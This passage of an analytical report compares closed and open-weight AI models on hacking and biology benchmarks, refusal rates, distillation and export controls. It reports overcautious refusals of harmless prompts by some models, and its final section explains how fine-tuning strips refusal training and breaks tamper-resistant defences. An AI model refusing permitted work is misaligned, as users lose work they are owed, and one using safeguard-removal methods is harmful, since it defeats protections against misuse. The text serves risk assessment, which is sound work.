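CAISI combines benchmarks in a similar way and found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking, a lag of four months, and GPT-5.2 in overall ability, a lag of six months. Epoch AI found the reverse, with open models four months behind in general and six to seven months behind at hacking. The two organisations used different tests and different open models, and their disagreement is a reason to doubt that hacking always has the longer lag.

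A third approach measures time horizons on hacking tasks. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of work by Lyptus Research, estimates that the best closed models of early 2026 could handle tasks that take an expert a little over three hours. That time horizon had doubled every 5.7 months among models released since 2024. The open-weight GLM-5 was also 5.7 months behind, so on that trend it could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models of its day could.

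| Open-weight model | Closed level it matched | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Trend of closed models | Time horizon, in *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | 5.7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI, short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | AISI, short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI, "The Last Ones" | Just under 7 months |
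| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI, combined hacking tests | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | Mantell and Stewart, Cyber ECI | 6–7 months, as of October |

The token budget can matter as much as the lag. When the researchers used a budget of 10 million tokens to rerun the tasks GPT-5.3-Codex had failed, its time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that increase equals ten months of progress. Rerunning only the failed tasks gives the model a second chance at them, so the true effect of the budget is smaller. But someone with an older open model and plenty of computing power may be able to make up part of the lag, at least on tasks where the model doesn't stall.

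The fall in the lag from 6–10 months to 4–7 gives defenders less time before open models catch up, but open models may be no closer in ability, because progress has also accelerated. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. At the slower rate, a lag of 6–10 months means that closed models can handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open models can. At the faster rate, a lag of 4–7 months means they can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

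### The April 2026 jump

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations on 7 April 2026 so that they could secure important software, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later that month. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). A version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in May completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the same version also completed a second network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts and never completed "Cooling Tower".

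The jump tested whether the usual lag would hold. If closed models had stayed on the old trend, they would have reached Mythos Preview's level in about November 2026. Open models following the same trend four to seven months later would have reached it between March and June 2027.

By October 2026, open-weight models were already close. Lambert (2026) argued in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold "by all measures". The Cyber ECI does not support this, since it puts GLM-5.3 two points below GPT-5.5 and five below Mythos Preview. Some of the scores are based on so few tests that a two-point difference means little, but the five-point difference is harder to dismiss.

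AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, provides stronger evidence. It compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the older ones. Mythos 5 succeeded Mythos Preview in June and is modestly better at hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, about seven months after Mythos Preview, a little over six months after GPT-5.5 and five months after Mythos 5. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held".

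On simulated networks, then, the April interval closed after about seven months, well ahead of the old trend. The improvement since July is striking because Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more post-training (training done after the base model is built), according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Moonshot says it also cut hacking data while doing this, Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The cut may help explain why the model was five months behind on AISI's networks but, according to Raschka, only 64 days behind on general ability.

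There is less evidence about writing exploits. AISI's comparison covers attacks on networks. In July, Kimi K3 failed to run arbitrary code on any ExploitBench flaw. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have fixed that weakness since, but good results on three networks do not show that it did. If no open model had matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits by early December, the lag had reached eight months.

Closed models have meanwhile moved further ahead. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 171 on the Cyber ECI, 11 points above GLM-5.3. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes AISI's hardest simulated network, which has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and no planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, using routes AISI had not planned. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed the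 hardest network in AISI's December comparison, so open models have not yet matched this newer advance.

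## The lag in biological knowledge

Open-weight models answer laboratory questions about viruses far better than the expert virologists who took the same tests. On one test they matched the closed frontier within about three months, but on another they had still not matched a closed model that was almost a year old. High scores are weaker evidence of danger in biology than in hacking, where researchers can at least test whether an attack works on a simulated network. Making a biological weapon requires hands-on work, and trials have not yet shown that an AI model enables novices to complete it.

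### The first safeguards

Anthropic first applied stronger biological safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It calls this tier AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) and intends it for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and then use, weapons such as a pandemic pathogen. Anthropic called the step precautionary because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" (Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, the first product it treated as having "High" biological capability.

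Both companies acted because they could no longer show that their models were safe, so neither gave a score that an open-weight model could later match. Anthropic's evidence included a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, but the company did not publish the scoring rubric, and outsiders can't repeat the trial with an open model. Ho and Berg point out that people rarely know how one company's model would do on another company's private tests. Measuring the lag therefore depends on tests that outsiders have run on both closed and open models.

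### What the virology test measures

Most of those tests come from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Its best-known test, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments, many of which include images. The questions cover methods that could serve both medicine and misuse, but leave out openly hazardous material. They test practical knowledge that specialists learn in the lab and seldom write down.

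Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks out all the true ones and no false ones. Random guessing succeeds about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% with ten. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts.

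This scoring rule magnifies differences. If a question has six statements, a model that judges each correctly 87% of the time gets the question right 43% of the time, while one that judges each correctly 78% of the time gets it right 23% of the time. So o3 may have been only modestly better than the experts on each statement and still have doubled their score.

SecureBio has three similar tests without images. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory work, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work on the pathogens that most worry biosecurity experts. World-Class Biology has 96 written-answer questions that only a handful of specialists could be expected to answer.

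### When open models caught up

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has the fullest set of open-weight scores. The American company published it in November with Beam, its first open-weight model. The company ran Beam and twelve other open-weight models on all four tests, though for virology it used only the 107 questions without images from a revised version of the test. Experts score 21.1% on those questions.

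| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI releases o3, which scores about twice as high as experts on the virology test |
| May 2025 | Anthropic applies ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI applies its "High" biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent |
| August 2025 | OpenAI publishes gpt-oss-120b, which beats the expert reference scores on molecular biology and human pathogens |
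| April 2026 | Moonshot AI publishes Kimi K2.6, which scores 2.4 times as high as experts on the text-only virology questions |
| June 2026 | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2, which scores 2.7 times as high as experts on those questions |

*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) also found that o3 did twice as well as experts on an earlier version of the text-only questions. Open-weight models had therefore reached o3's level by April 2026 at the latest, a year after its release. They may have reached it sooner, because Reflection AI tested few models from 2025. Every model it did test, including gpt-oss-120b, scored at least 48.3% on the human pathogen test, against an expert reference of 31%. So three months after Anthropic introduced its safeguards, anyone could download a model, gpt-oss-120b, that outscored experts on that test.

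For a more recent comparison, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of the closed model GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

| Test | Expert reference | GPT-5.5 | Best open-weight model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 56.2% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Human pathogens | 31% | 64.7% | 61% (Beam) |
| World-Class Biology | 14% | 53.2% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology | 22.1% in full, 21.1% text-only | 52.0% in full | 56.4% text-only (GLM-5.2) |

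The virology scores are not comparable, because GPT-5.5 also had to answer questions that included images. The other rows are roughly comparable. SecureBio and Reflection AI used different settings, and Reflection AI's version of the pathogen test dates from July, so gaps of two or three points mean little. Reflection AI also left out Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model overall.

Open models seem to catch up on common laboratory knowledge well before they catch up on rare expertise. If the scores are taken at face value, Kimi K3 matched GPT-5.5 on molecular biology three months after GPT-5.5 was released. On human pathogens, no open model in the comparison had matched GPT-5.5 by November, about seven months after its release. The lag is longest on World-Class Biology, where GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, scored 56.2% on the questions it answered. Eleven months later,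 the best open-weight score was still eight points lower.

Refusals make these dates less certain. Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the molecular biology questions, but SecureBio found that it did better than GPT-5.5 on the rest. If Opus 4 would have done as well on the questions it refused, closed models had reached this level by May 2025, and Kimi K3 took fourteen months to match them instead of three. Fourteen months is probably too long, because the questions a model answers may be easier than those it refuses. Refusals can also make the lag look shorter. GPT-5.2 refused about 16% of the World-Class Biology questions, and counting those as wrong lowers its score to about 47%, just below Kimi K3's.

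On multi-step computer tasks in biology, open models show a weakness they also have in hacking. Reflection AI gave the thirteen models it tested two biological design tasks, each with ten cases, and let them write and run programs. Three models succeeded on every attempt at the easier task. On the harder one, Kimi K3 led with an average score of 46.2%. Beam averaged 27.9%, but scored 51.6% when Reflection AI counted only the best of three attempts at each case. A user who can recognise a good answer could keep trying until Beam produced one, but a novice often can't tell whether an answer is good.

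### Refusing is a separate matter from knowing

A model's refusal rate depends on what its developer trained it to decline, and does not necessarily rise with its knowledge. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology but refused none of the tasks in either area. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

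GLM-5.2 does refuse some biological requests. CAISI found that it answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. This result probably differs from SaferAI's because the requests took a different form. In CAISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions but never refused to build an exploit when the request came as an ordinary technical task.

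The broadest comparison of refusals is *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a SecureBio benchmark of 542 prompts written by 15 specialists with doctorates. A model should refuse 398 of the prompts when they come from the general public: 249 on the most dangerous topics and 149 on legitimate research that others could misuse. The other 144 are harmless, though many are close to dangerous topics. The researchers gave each prompt to 52 models, ten times per model.

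Refusal rates on the dangerous prompts ranged from 5.6% for the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Among the open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b had the highest rate at 47.1%, followed by the smaller gpt-oss model at 37.1% and GLM-5.2 at 33.4%. Kimi K2.5 refused fewer than 30% of the dangerous prompts and was slightly more likely than most models to refuse harmless ones. Sonnet 4.6 was also strict with harmless prompts, answering only 76.3% of them.

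Two Anthropic models released together in May 2025 show how much refusal rates depend on the developer's choice of safeguards. Opus 4, which had the ASL-3 safeguards, refused just over 90% of the dangerous prompts, while Sonnet 4, which did not have them, refused 28.1%, a lower rate than GLM-5.2's. Open-weight models as a group still refused less often than closed models, but many older closed models were just as permissive.

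A closed model's refusal rate can also change without a new release. When Marshall and colleagues repeated the test in July, a few weeks after the first run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of dangerous prompts, up from 45.5%, because Google had added a filter outside the model. GPT-5.5's refusal rate had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%.

Newer open-weight models refuse more. Reflection AI reports refusal rates of 77.1% for Muse Glimmer and 64.6% for Beam, while ten of the other eleven models stayed below 36%. Reflection AI's scoring seems more generous than SecureBio's, since it gives gpt-oss-120b 61.3%, while SecureBio gives it 47.1%. Even if the two new models' scores are 14 points too high, they still refuse at least half the time. The higher refusal rates probably do little to extend the safeguard lifetime, because users can often undo refusal training once they have the weights.

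Someone intent on misuse can also choose the most permissive model. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. But BioTIER records whether a model gives a substantive answer, not whether the answer is correct, and some answers from DeepSeek-V3.1, an older model, may be wrong or useless. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues that strict closed models offer little practical security while capable, permissive open ones are freely available, and estimates that closed models lead by around four months. That figure appears to describe general ability, and the World-Class Biology scores suggest a longer lead for the rarest knowledge.

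### What happens in the laboratory

AI models help novices a great deal on written biology questions. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The novices still did worse than the models did alone, so even on written questions they didn't get the full benefit of the models.

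That advantage is much smaller in laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted virology-related laboratory tasks. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. The trial found no statistically significant overall benefit from AI. The best estimate was that AI users succeeded 1.4 times as often on a typical task, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times.

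This result is only weak evidence that AI doesn't help. Marshall and colleagues note that so many people in both groups failed to complete the full sequence that the trial had little power to detect a difference. AI users did seem to get further on some individual steps. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller trial, with ten participants, that was also inconclusive.

This is partly because a question-and-answer test doesn't require steady hands, a working laboratory or the experience to notice that something looks wrong. Ho and Berg consider this a serious objection to the tests but doubt that it is decisive, because virologists do not rank manual skill far above the other obstacles and many people already have access to a suitable laboratory. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* summarises a talk in which a SecureBio researcher said that the team had tested AI-written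 protocols in real laboratories and that they worked. If so, the novices' main difficulty may have been following good instructions or telling them from bad ones.

The newest trial used open-weight models but involved no laboratory work. Reflection AI gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to plan how to make a dangerous virus, half with Kimi K3 and half with Beam. Eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total. Reflection AI concludes that neither model offers novices material help, but the trial had no group without AI, so it could not directly measure how much the models helped. Averaging also understates the importance of the one high score, because a biological attack may need only one capable person.

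Trained biologists may gain more than novices. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview with 33 PhD biologists, those using the model averaged 0.64 on a planning exercise, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, though no plan was fully workable. A 2026 literature review found no laboratory trial with trained biologists. This gap is serious because they already have the manual skills that novices lack, so they are the most likely to lack only the knowledge a model could supply.

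### Why the lag in danger may differ

The lag could be longer for dangerous capability than for test scores. Open-weight models are furthest behind on rare expertise and do the harder design tasks unreliably, and a real attempt would need both knowledge and consistency. If the main obstacle is physical skill, the dangerous ability may not exist in any model yet. In that case, open-weight models could match closed models on every test without making an attack by a novice much more likely.

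The lag could also be shorter for misusers, who get only the help that a model doesn't refuse to give. An open-weight model that scores 48% and answers almost everything may be more useful to them, from the day of its release, than a closed one that scores 56% and refuses the questions that matter. This advantage depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work, and they are imperfect. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5's refusals sometimes contained part of the answer. It judged that the model's tendency to discuss concepts while withholding practical detail probably limits the help novices get, but might still leave experienced people with useful guidance.

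People will probably have to decide on safeguards before they know which of these is right. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* calls the link between test scores and real-world risk an open question, and laboratory trials are slow. The trial by Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, around when Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their safeguards, and its results came out in February 2026. By April, open-weight models had reached o3's level on the virology test. A trial of today's closed models could easily take as long, and an open-weight equivalent might be released before the results are.

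## What makes the lag longer or shorter

Open-weight developers have far less computing power than the leading closed ones, yet they trail by only months. They stay this close because training a model to a given level gets cheaper every year and because they can copy much of what the leaders do. In late 2026 the US government restricted their access to chips, and American laboratories made copying harder. Both changes could lengthen the lag in 2027.

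### Falling training costs

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how an ability spreads from the richest developers to the rest. The cost of training a model to a given level of performance depends on how much computation ("compute") a dollar buys and how much compute that performance requires. AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years between 2006 and 2021. The compute needed for 93% accuracy on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Reaching that accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

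When training gets cheaper, developers with smaller budgets can reach abilities that only the leaders could afford before (the "access effect"), and the leaders can build better models with their existing budgets (the "performance effect"). Old abilities therefore spread while the leaders stay ahead. Smaller developers can still catch up on tasks where extra ability eventually stops being useful. The access effect matters most for misuse, because someone who needs a particular skill can use any model that has it, even if a better one exists.

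A simple formula gives the resulting lag. Let the leader have *r* times the follower's compute, and let the compute needed for a fixed ability fall by a factor of *g* each year. If nothing else changes:

lag in years = log *r* / log *g*

Suppose the compute needed to reach a given ability falls threefold a year, and the follower has a quarter of the leader's compute. After 12 months the ability takes a third of the original compute, which is still more than the follower has. The requirement falls to a quarter about three months later, so the lag is about 15 months. The threefold rate is an assumption, since the measured rates above are for image recognition and chips.

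The real difference in compute is larger. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. The formula gives a lag of 25 months for a tenfold difference, but most estimates of the general lag in 2026 are between two and ten months. For falling compute requirements alone to produce a four-month lag, the compute needed to train an equivalent model would have to fall a thousandfold a year.

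Growth in the follower's own compute budget explains part of the difference. If that budget also triples every year, the follower overcomes a fourfold disadvantage in less than eight months and a tenfold one in about 13 months.

Followers also save money by copying ideas. Leading laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments, many of which fail, and a follower that knows what worked can skip some of them. After OpenAI released o1, several laboratories built their own reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute used for o1, though its figure for o1 is a rough guess. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release.

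Cloutier and colleagues see a cycle in which a closed developer makes a research advance and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and close the gap. The lag should therefore be longest when the advance is a new idea that outsiders have to reconstruct.

Epoch AI doubts that copied ideas alone can make up for a tenfold difference in compute, for three reasons. A follower that understood an advance on the day of its release might still need three months for a new training run. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they have not been able to copy everything. The leaders can copy too, and open-weight developers make this easy by publishing their work.

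### Distillation

Developers routinely distil their own models, training a smaller one on a larger one's outputs, to make cheaper versions. They object when competitors distil their models without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The requests concentrated on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

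The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, later accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Fable 5 came out only weeks before Kimi K3, so any such training must have happened late in Kimi K3's development.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic says it identified the developers from internet addresses, request data and, in some cases, information from other companies. But Anthropic competes with these developers, and it wrote its account partly to defend export controls, which it supports. Even if Anthropic counted the exchanges correctly, their number does not measure how much they improved the developers' models.

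Epoch AI tried to estimate the benefit of distillation and found the evidence "patchy". When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, the saving in compute was several-fold on one science test and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test. In a broader comparison, the open model Olmo 3 outperformed others of its size after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold difference in compute several-fold but does not close it.

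A saving of "several times" could shorten the lag by very different amounts. Assuming training costs fall threefold each year, distillation shortens the lag by about eight months if it halves the cost, and by about 20 months if it cuts the cost sixfold. The sixfold cut would reduce the lag predicted for a tenfold difference from 25 months to less than six, which is close to the measured lag. But growing budgets and copied ideas could explain much of the same reduction, so the match is not evidence that distillation is the main cause.

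Distillation probably transfers some skills better than others. A model can learn only from the answers the source model gives, and Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with hacking. A dataset built from Claude's answers would therefore contain a lot of ordinary programming and little on writing exploits. The Decoder suggests this is why Kimi K3 was strong on general tests but weak at exploits. If so, filters on a closed model stop individual misusers and also lengthen the lag for the skills they block, because competitors cannot collect examples.

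Another possible explanation is that writing exploits takes long trial and error, which a model may not learn well by imitation, regardless of what the source model refuses. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, argues that distillation already matters less for this reason. Developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. But a stronger model can help with reinforcement learning too. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for it, and that distillers also use closed models to generate the practice tasks.

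The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to one person familiar with the matter. This suggests that distillation still matters, but it is one anonymous account, and Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, the same month.

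### More training on the same base model

An open-weight developer can improve a model considerably without building a new base model, by repeating only the post-training.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, about two months after GLM-5.2. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to post-training on the same base model. It also says that hacking ability developed "faster than we expected" and that scores on tests of exploitation more than doubled.

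The news site KrASIA reported Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. GLM-5.2 had scored 24.4% when UK AISI and CAISI tested it in July, and Mythos Preview had scored 57.2% in an earlier CAISI test. If Z.ai's test is comparable with these, two months of work brought an open model within three points of Mythos Preview, a closed model that was four months old. GLM-5.3 was still weaker than Mythos 5 on longer work. In a timed test, it completed 105 attack-development tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247.

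These gains may have come from training on ordinary programming rather than on attacks. Constellation Research quotes Z.ai as saying it replaced exercise-like coding tasks with ones closer to real engineering and research. Finding and exploiting a software flaw also requires long, careful programming work, so training on such tasks could also make a model better at attacks.

Post-training probably shortens the lag more in hacking than in biology. Lambert expects open models to stay close behind in coding, partly because a program can check whether code works. A program can also check whether an exploit works, but someone has to carry out a laboratory protocol to check it. This difference may help explain why open models remain further behind on rare biological expertise.

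A model's scores on release day can also understate the danger of publishing it, because anyone with enough skill and computing power can continue training the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledges it cannot control how people modify GLM-5.3 after publication. Reusing a base model saves time, which may be one reason Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag in general ability is short.

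### Access to chips

US export controls have limited China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

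*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the rule requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold is a combined "total processing performance" of 12 million, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that share work as one system count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between them. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

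The rule could slow the main open-weight developers considerably. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.ai had hoped to release GLM-5.5, which has about three trillion parameters (weights), by the end of 2026, but one source now expects the rule to delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Both forecasts come from unnamed people, and Moonshot may not lose all of its access.

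The formula for training costs shows how such a loss could affect the lag. If training costs fall threefold a year and the follower's compute also triples each year, freezing its compute doubles the lag, because the follower can then catch up only through cheaper training. Longer intervals between releases would add to the delay. An ability that is ready at a random time waits an average of three months for the next release if releases come every six months, and six months if they come once a year.

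Meanwhile, the leading developers are still increasing their spending on compute. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's is growing fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If Chinese developers cannot increase their compute at a similar rate, they will have a larger compute deficit to make up for each new ability.

Earlier export controls are a reason to be cautious about these predictions. In April, Epoch AI judged that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers had probably not changed much, despite years of restrictions. It noted that Chinese companies could smuggle chips as well as rent them, and might eventually make enough of their own. The new rule also leaves American open-weight developers with full access to chips. If Chinese releases slow down, the lag may come to depend on companies such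 as Amazon, whose Ergo model is already fairly close to Kimi K3.1 Pro in general ability.

It will be hard to tell whether the chip rule or the action against distillation caused any slowdown. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes both as hitting Chinese developers at the same time. The two restrictions also interact. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, but a developer short of chips also has more reason to distil, because distillation saves compute.

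### Models that closed developers keep internal

A closed developer may use a new model internally for months before releasing it. Suppose it finishes training a model in January and releases it in July, and an open-weight equivalent appears in October. The technical gap is nine months (or somewhat less if the open developer also delayed its release), but the lag is only three.

The effect of a longer release delay on the lag depends on how open developers catch up. If they work independently, delaying the closed model from July to September leaves the open release in October and cuts the lag from three months to one. If they have to study or distil the closed model first, the open release slips to December and the lag stays at three months. The real effect is probably somewhere in between, because some ideas spread through staff who change jobs, while distillation requires access to the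 model.

So a shorter lag is not always bad. In the independent case, misusers get an open-weight equivalent in October either way, but they have two fewer months before then to try to get around the closed model's safeguards. The public also has two fewer months to use the closed model for defence. If the developer holds its model back past October, the public first gets the ability from the open-weight model, without any closed safeguards, so there is no safeguard lifetime.

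Internal models could also widen the technical gap. A company can use its best model to speed up its own research, and the leaders have the compute to run many more copies. Epoch AI thought in April that this advantage was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected it to grow within a few years. Keeping the strongest models internal, or limiting them to selected customers, would also keep competitors from distilling them. The measured lag could then stay at a few months while the leaders moved much further ahead in private.

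### Weights that few people can run

Publishing weights makes a model available to everyone, but the largest models do not fit in an ordinary computer's memory. Each parameter takes one byte when stored in eight bits, or half a byte when compressed to four, which usually lowers quality somewhat. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory.

| Model size | Memory at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Gaming cards needed at 4 bits |
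|---|---|---|---|
| 33 billion parameters | 33 GB | 17 GB | 1 |
| 750 billion (GLM-5.4) | 750 GB | 375 GB | 12 |
| 3 trillion (planned for GLM-5.5) | 3,000 GB | 1,500 GB | 47 |

These are minimums, because a running model also needs memory for the text it is processing. Someone can store part of a model in cheaper memory, but the model then runs much more slowly.

People who want to run a model at home have to wait until one small enough for their hardware is good enough. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the real delay may be somewhat longer. The finding is more than a year old and does not show how soon a home computer could match the models of late 2026.

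The lag probably varies by skill. The smallest model DeepSeek distilled from R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept most of R1's mathematical ability, scoring 83.9% on one test against R1's 97.3%. On graduate-level science questions, it scored only 33.8% against R1's 71.5%. Small models have less room for facts, so models that run on home computers may take longer to gain rare biological knowledge than programming skill.

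Hardware is a much weaker barrier for people who can pay, because they can rent the chips for a few hours or use a hosting company. Epoch AI found that the price of running a model at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. It also estimated that GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits cost roughly $1,000 each. A criminal group could afford that on the day the weights come out, while an individual who wants to run the model privately at home may have to wait several more months.

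## Which safeguards survive the release of weights

An open-weight equivalent ends the protection provided by a closed model's safeguards only if people can get the dangerous ability from the open one. A developer could try to prevent that by training the open model to refuse in a way that users can't undo, or by filtering dangerous material out of its training data. No refusal training has yet held up against determined attackers. Filtering has worked much better in biology, though only in models far smaller than today's frontier models, and it looks less promising for hacking.

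### Refusals and tamper-resistant training

Refusal training changes how a model responds to certain requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so a little further training can teach the model to answer again. OpenAI confirmed this when it tested gpt-oss for worst-case misuse before release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that refusals fell to nearly zero while general ability held up. Tse and colleagues note that refusals can also weaken by accident when a business trains a model on its own harmless data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

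Tamper-resistant training is meant to make this retraining harder. In one approach, the developer repeatedly attacks a copy of the model during training and adjusts the original so that the same attack achieves less. Another, called circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text. Researchers usually measure success by how many training steps (small updates to the weights) an attacker needs to undo the safeguard.

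These defences have tended to look better in the papers that introduce them than in later tests. Casper and colleagues find that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while outside testers break even the best defences within several hundred training steps. Part of the difference is in the units, because one step can use several examples, but the choice of tests also matters. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examined four well-known defences and found that their developers had no safety test in common.

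Hossain and colleagues then ran nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defences. For each pairing of attack and model, they tried 40 settings and, among those that preserved at least 90% of the model's score on a general-knowledge test, kept the one that made it most harmful. They rated harmfulness from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model answered harmful requests, and every model ended above 0.74.

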